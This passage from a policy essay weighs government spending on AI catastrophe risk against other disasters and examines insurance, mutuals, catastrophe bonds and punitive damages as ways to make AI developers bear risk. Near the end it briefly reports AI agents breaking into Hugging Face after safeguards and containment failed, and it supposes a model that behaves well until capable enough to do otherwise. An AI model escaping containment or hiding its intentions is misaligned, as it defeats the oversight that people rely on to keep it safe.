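Someone who accepts Chevalier's figure should reject spending 1% of GDP against a 1% risk, but could still support spending $1 billion a year if the work removes at least 1/250 of the risk.

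A commenter on the 2025 post raised a harder comparison, with the best global health charities, which save a life for about $5,000 with near-certainty. That is some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation, but the $10 million is the value of a life, not the cost of saving one through AI safety work. A billion dollars given to those charities would save about 200,000 people. To save as many of the world's eight billion people in expectation, a billion dollars of safety work would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or one part in 400 of a 1% risk, and nobody knows whether it does. The post's author replied that Jones was writing for governments, which use their own value of life and count their own citizens.

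### Paying for more than one catastrophe

A government also has to guard against pandemics, nuclear war and earthquakes, and a household faces a small version of the same problem. Suppose a family with an income of $75,000 can buy ten kinds of protection against risks such as fire, flood, illness and burglary. Each costs $3,000 a year, and the family would pay up to $3,500 for any one of them alone. Each is worth buying on its own, but all ten would cost $30,000 a year. Under logarithmic utility, if each protection adds the same well-being whichever others the family has, the family should buy four. Paying for a fifth would reduce its well-being by more than the protection would add.

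Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove in *Averting Catastrophes* that the same is true of a society facing several large disasters. In their small example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and at that date. Well-being is the sum over the two dates of minus one divided by consumption.

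| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe, so preventing either one at a cost of 35% passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But society would give up only 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% the separate amounts add up to, so the best choice is to prevent just one, even though the two are identical.

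Martin and Pindyck then made rough estimates for seven dangers: a mega-virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Taken alone, each was worth the cost of preventing. With the same utility curve as in the small example, society should prevent all of them except the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With a much stronger dislike of poverty, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call the numbers speculative and largely illustrative, so the list is no guide to climate policy, but it shows how easily the ranking changes.

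AI isn't on their list, but their rule can be applied to it. A society already preventing the five dangers should take on another small project only if its benefit is at least about 1.45 times its cost. With the stronger dislike of poverty, the threshold rises to about 4.8 times. Showing that AI safety work is worth slightly more than it costs is therefore not enough to show that a government should pay for it.

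The rule fits extinction less well than it fits AI disasters that leave people poorer. Suppose two unrelated dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it from 50% to 100%, so protection against one makes protection against the other more valuable. If each risk is only 1%, this effect is tiny.

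Crowding-out is also tiny when the sums are small. It can't explain why the United States spends so little on asteroids, because $300 million a year is too little to affect the country's other choices. It matters mainly for budgets as large as the 8.1% or 15.8% of GDP in Jones's model. A government that accepted one of those for AI, and similar sums for pandemics and nuclear war, would be adding up figures that its advisers had calculated separately, each as if preventing the other dangers cost nothing.

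## Using real insurers to reduce AI risk

Insurance policies only compensate for losses, but insurers have often prevented them by inspecting buildings, writing safety rules and paying for research. If they did the same for AI, premiums would fund some prevention as well as payouts.

### How fire insurers came to pay for prevention

In 1752 Benjamin Franklin and other Philadelphians founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders). According to *The Philadelphia Contributionship*, a popular history, it wrote 143 policies that year and had no fires. It had no claims record to guide its prices, so it relied on inspection. *Surveying the Present*, an essay from the company's archive, describes how two of the city's leading master builders surveyed each house before the directors set a rate. Brick houses with nine-inch shared walls and a door onto a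 railed roof got the best rates, and owners of wooden houses paid the most. From 1768 the company would not survey a house outside the city until the owner had fitted roof rails and a trap door.

The Philadelphia Contributionship stopped insuring wooden buildings in 1769. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's entry *Philadelphia Contributionship* credits this refusal with helping to turn Philadelphia into a city of brick row houses. The refusal alone was not enough, because owners could still build in wood without insurance. In 1795 the city's insurers were petitioning for a ban on wooden buildings in crowded districts, according to the company's *Timeline*.

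The company's policyholders also voted in 1784 against insuring houses with trees in front, since trees could feed a fire. Owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival insurer called the Green Tree. The Contributionship dropped its ban in 1810, and in 1823 it stopped requiring a larger deposit for houses with trees. Competition can undermine an insurer's safety rule whether the rule is sensible or too strict, as the tree rule perhaps was.

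In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer from fire. The insurer refused, so he and other mill owners founded a mutual insurance company. The factory mutuals that followed inspected their members' mills and pressed the owners to install sprinklers.

Electricity then became a new cause of fires. In 1894 fire insurers backed a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it was accountable to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn.

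### How bearing a loss can lead to prevention

The fully insured household had no reason to buy its $150-a-year sprinkler system. An insurer can restore the reason in four steps.

1. The insurer will owe $400,000 if the house burns down, so it sends an inspector to find out how likely that is.
2. The inspector reports that a sprinkler would cut expected claims by $200 a year.
3. The insurer offers a $175 discount to a household that installs one. The household gains $25 a year, and so does the insurer.
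4. The policy requires the household to maintain the sprinkler, and the insurer checks.

This only undoes the moral hazard that the insurance created. To do better, an insurer has to deal with customers who would take too little care even without cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. Suppose a large company, which cares only about average losses, could fit a fire-resistant roof for $250 a year. The roof would cut the company's expected loss by $200 and its neighbours' by $100, so the company would not buy it. An insurer that covered the whole street would save $300 in claims and could offer a $275 discount, which would make the roof worth buying. If a rival insured the neighbours, the insurer would save only $200, too little to fund a discount that covered the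 roof's cost.

Cristian Trout, a researcher who studies insurance as a way of governing AI, thinks AI companies resemble the owner of that roof, because their competitors share the benefits of their safety research. One company's disaster could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, but each would rather the others paid to prevent it. They are also racing one another, and many are young companies whose founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer covering several of them would have less reason to rush and more reason to pay for research they could all use.

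### Evidence for and against

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often act as private regulators. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz responded in 2022 with examples of insurers that had failed to do so. They objected, among other things, that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may then lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects the evidence from both sides.

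The results for drivers are mixed. In one US study, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than others, and became 30% safer. Another study found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance.

The pattern is clearer in pollution insurance, which sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent spills but seems to have made them more careful about large oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Trout argues this is because an insurer can wait for claims data when losses are small, but has to study the danger in advance when one bad year of large losses could ruin it.

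Trout's main example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. In the 1970s insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while the latest government study at the time put the rate at one per 20,000. The insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. Serious incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than nine-tenths, and Trout attributes this partly to insurers. Government inspectors were watching the same plants, so nobody can say how much of the fall the insurers caused.

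The worst failures come from liability insurance, because the insurer can save money either by preventing harm or by making it harder to prove. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduces what the insurer pays without making the company safer. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so hiding evidence of negligence would matter less.

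### What insurers do about AI now

Most business policies were written before insurers had thought about AI, and in 2025 brokers generally expected those policies to cover the ordinary AI losses that had occurred so far. Insurers have since been deciding which of those losses to keep covering.

| Loss | What insurers do |
|---|---|
| An AI model performs worse than promised | Munich Re has covered this since 2018 |
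| Chatbot errors and invented facts | Lloyd's underwriters backed policies by July 2026 |
| Security failures caused by AI, and deepfake fraud | Some cyber insurers had extended their cover by July 2026 |
| Claims from generative AI under general liability policies | Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions in November 2025 |
| Multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic | Insurers were balking by January 2026 |
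| War-like acts, radiological harm, failure of critical infrastructure | Existing policies almost always exclude these |

By September 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) had proposed government measures to bring insurers back. In October, Insurance Journal reported that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, had warned that AI exclusions could create uncertainty.

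Excluding AI losses from insurance policies can encourage care. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* points out that if regulators approve broad exclusions, companies could have to pay perhaps billions of dollars themselves for their AI's false statements. A company that bears its own losses has no moral hazard, but it also has no insurer inspecting it, and its victims can collect only what it owns.

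New companies have begun to fill the gap. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. AIUC writes safety standards for businesses that use AI, and businesses that meet them can buy a policy from one of the large insurers it works with.

### Three proposals, and who makes them

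The loosest proposal relies on customers and needs no law. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe small AI vendors who need insurance to win contracts from large businesses. To get it, they must pass audits and install the safeguards the insurer requires. This should work for a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice, but it is weaker against harm to outsiders. For example, an AI agent might break into the computers of a hospital that was never the vendor's customer and so had no contract to withhold.

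Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory for the developers of the most advanced models. He mainly criticises a rival plan in which the government licenses private organisations to certify AI companies as safe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own examiners, as banks chose the rating agencies that approved their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. By contrast, an insurer would have to pay if it approved a dangerous company. Insurers would judge the technology, and the government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

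Under Weil's plan, developers would still choose and pay their insurers. An insurer that wants a share of a new market may charge too little at first and hope to learn from the claims. Trout expects this if the required cover is small. Weil replies that underpricing costs insurers money and that they have priced new dangers in the past, including satellites before any had been lost. That reply works for losses frequent enough for an insurer to lose money on a pricing mistake within a few years.

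Trout's version of compulsory cover would apply to only a few developers and only to named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. It would also forbid "captives", the subsidiaries through which companies such as Google and Microsoft insure themselves. Based on talks with insurers, he expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year.

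AI companies could fill that gap by insuring one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared safety research. It should be cheaper than an ordinary insurer because it would return any surplus to its members. Members would also have a reason to watch each other because their own money would be at stake. If the companies refuse to cooperate, Trout proposes that the government threaten to make existing insurers offer the cover jointly, at a higher price.

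A mutual of five AI companies cannot pool risk the way an insurer of 100,000 houses does. If each paid $200 million a year, one $2 billion claim would use up two years' income, and a flaw common to all their models could produce five claims at once. Trout accepts that pooling works badly here and defends the mutual because it would inspect its members. A more awkward objection is that the members might agree on lax safety standards. In negligence cases, courts largely judge a company by what its industry normally does, so an insurer covering the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping those standards low. This is another reason Trout wants strict liability.

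| Proposal | Compulsory? | Who pays the claims | Advocates' connection to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cover with audits | No | Commercial insurers | Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout works there |
| Liability insurance for frontier developers | Yes | Commercial insurers | Weil is an academic who advises legislators |
| Mutual | Not at first | The AI companies together | The same three people from AIUC |

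AIUC's founders would gain from a larger insurance market, so their claims about how well insurance works need support from people who would not. Trout says he completed his longer study before joining the company and that the company did not fund it. In the study, he also argues against requiring broad cover for small accidents, a requirement that would probably have brought companies like AIUC the most customers.

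### Where cover and incentives stop

Suppose an AI company is worth $800 billion and its methods have a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident. The company cannot pay more than it has, so its own expected loss stops rising once the damage passes $800 billion.

| Damage | Share the company can pay | Society's expected loss per year | Company's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, about the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack | All | $100 million | $100 million |
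| $800 billion | All | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| $5 trillion | 16% | $50 billion | $8 billion |
| $16 trillion, one estimate of what Covid cost the United States | 5% | $160 billion | $8 billion |

If better security halved the chance of the $5 trillion accident and cost $10 billion a year, it would save society $25 billion a year but the company only $4 billion, so a company that cared only about its legal bills would refuse. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". The $800 billion also overstates what the company could pay, because it is what investors think the company is worth before the accident, and much of that value would vanish on the day it had to pay.

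Insurance would do little to raise the amount a company can pay victims. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Adding that to the company's own $800 billion would raise the share of losses that victims could recover after a $5 trillion accident from 16% to 16.4%. Even the entire spare capital of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would raise it only to 38%. The insurer's incentive is limited in the same way. With $20 billion at stake, it has no more reason to prevent a $5 trillion accident than a $20 billion one. Early fire insurers also faced losses they couldn't cover. South Carolina's Friendly Society was only five years old when a fire in Charleston ruined it in 1740.

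Weil treats the limit on a company's assets as a central reason to require insurance, while Trout came to think it matters less than the race between companies and their founders' overconfidence. They disagree partly because Trout tested a $20 billion loss, which Google or Microsoft could easily pay, though neither could pay $5 trillion. Trout is right that the calculation leaves out much of what motivates executives, who would also lose their future profits and reputations, and in the worst case their lives. But insurance does not make executives fear those losses more.

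No policy can cover extinction, and Weil concedes that the most extreme dangers are unlikely to affect premiums. He argues that insurance would still reduce these dangers indirectly, because the precautions against them are largely the same as those against ordinary losses. His example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where weakened safeguards and failed containment let the agents out, and a more dangerous system could escape through the same faults.

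The overlap is real for containment and for protecting models from theft, but much less certain for a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to do otherwise. Such a model would lead to no claims before a disaster, so its maker would pay low premiums until then.

### Reaching past the limit

Some proposals would make more money available to cover losses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes one in which AI companies would share liability for each other's disasters. Five companies worth $800 billion each could in theory pay $4 trillion of a $5 trillion loss, and each would have a reason to monitor the others. But a disaster caused by AI would probably cut the value of all five at once.

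Investors could put up money beforehand by buying catastrophe bonds, which Reti and Weil (2026) propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he too has a commercial interest. He and Weil estimate that buyers would expect to lose 2% a year and demand 10% to 14%, five to seven times the expected loss. The household with the $400,000 house would pay only about twice its expected loss. If five AI companies each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million, at most one ten-thousandth of a $5 trillion loss.

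The government could also charge AI developers in advance for the risk they create, much as Soares's scheme would have companies pay the people they put at risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory fees that rise with each developer's risk, in return for which the government would cover losses too large for insurers. The risk estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers, though honest answers could still be inaccurate.

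Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's actual loss, for near misses, which are accidents that did little damage but could have done far more. The damages would be large enough to hold the company financially responsible for the risk it took. Because the courts would act before a catastrophe, the company would still exist and could pay.

The size of the award follows from the table. With a 1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion accident, the company ignores $42 billion of the $50 billion expected loss. If near misses happened in one year out of ten, each award would have to be

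$42 billion ÷ 0.1 = $420 billion,

which the company could just about pay. If they happened in one year out of fifty, each award would have to be $2.1 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. At this size of loss, the method works fully only if near misses are at least 5.25 times as common as catastrophes. For extinction, with eight billion lives valued at $10 million each, they would have to be about 100,000 times as common. Smaller awards would still do some good, because a company that expected to pay $100 billion for a near miss would be more careful than one that expected to pay nothing.

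American courts would probably not go that far. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. In 1993 it had upheld a far higher ratio in a case where the potential harm was much larger than the actual harm, so a large award after a near miss might survive. But $420 billion for an accident that did $10 million of damage would be 42,000 times the loss. The court would also have to decide how likely the catastrophe had been, which forecasters have been unable to settle.

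Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near misses, as some insurers' lawyers already hide the findings of cyber investigations. Laws that force companies to report near misses would have to come first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects whistleblowers and makes major developers tell the state what safeguards they have. Some catastrophes may also come without a near miss, which would leave courts with nothing to punish beforehand.
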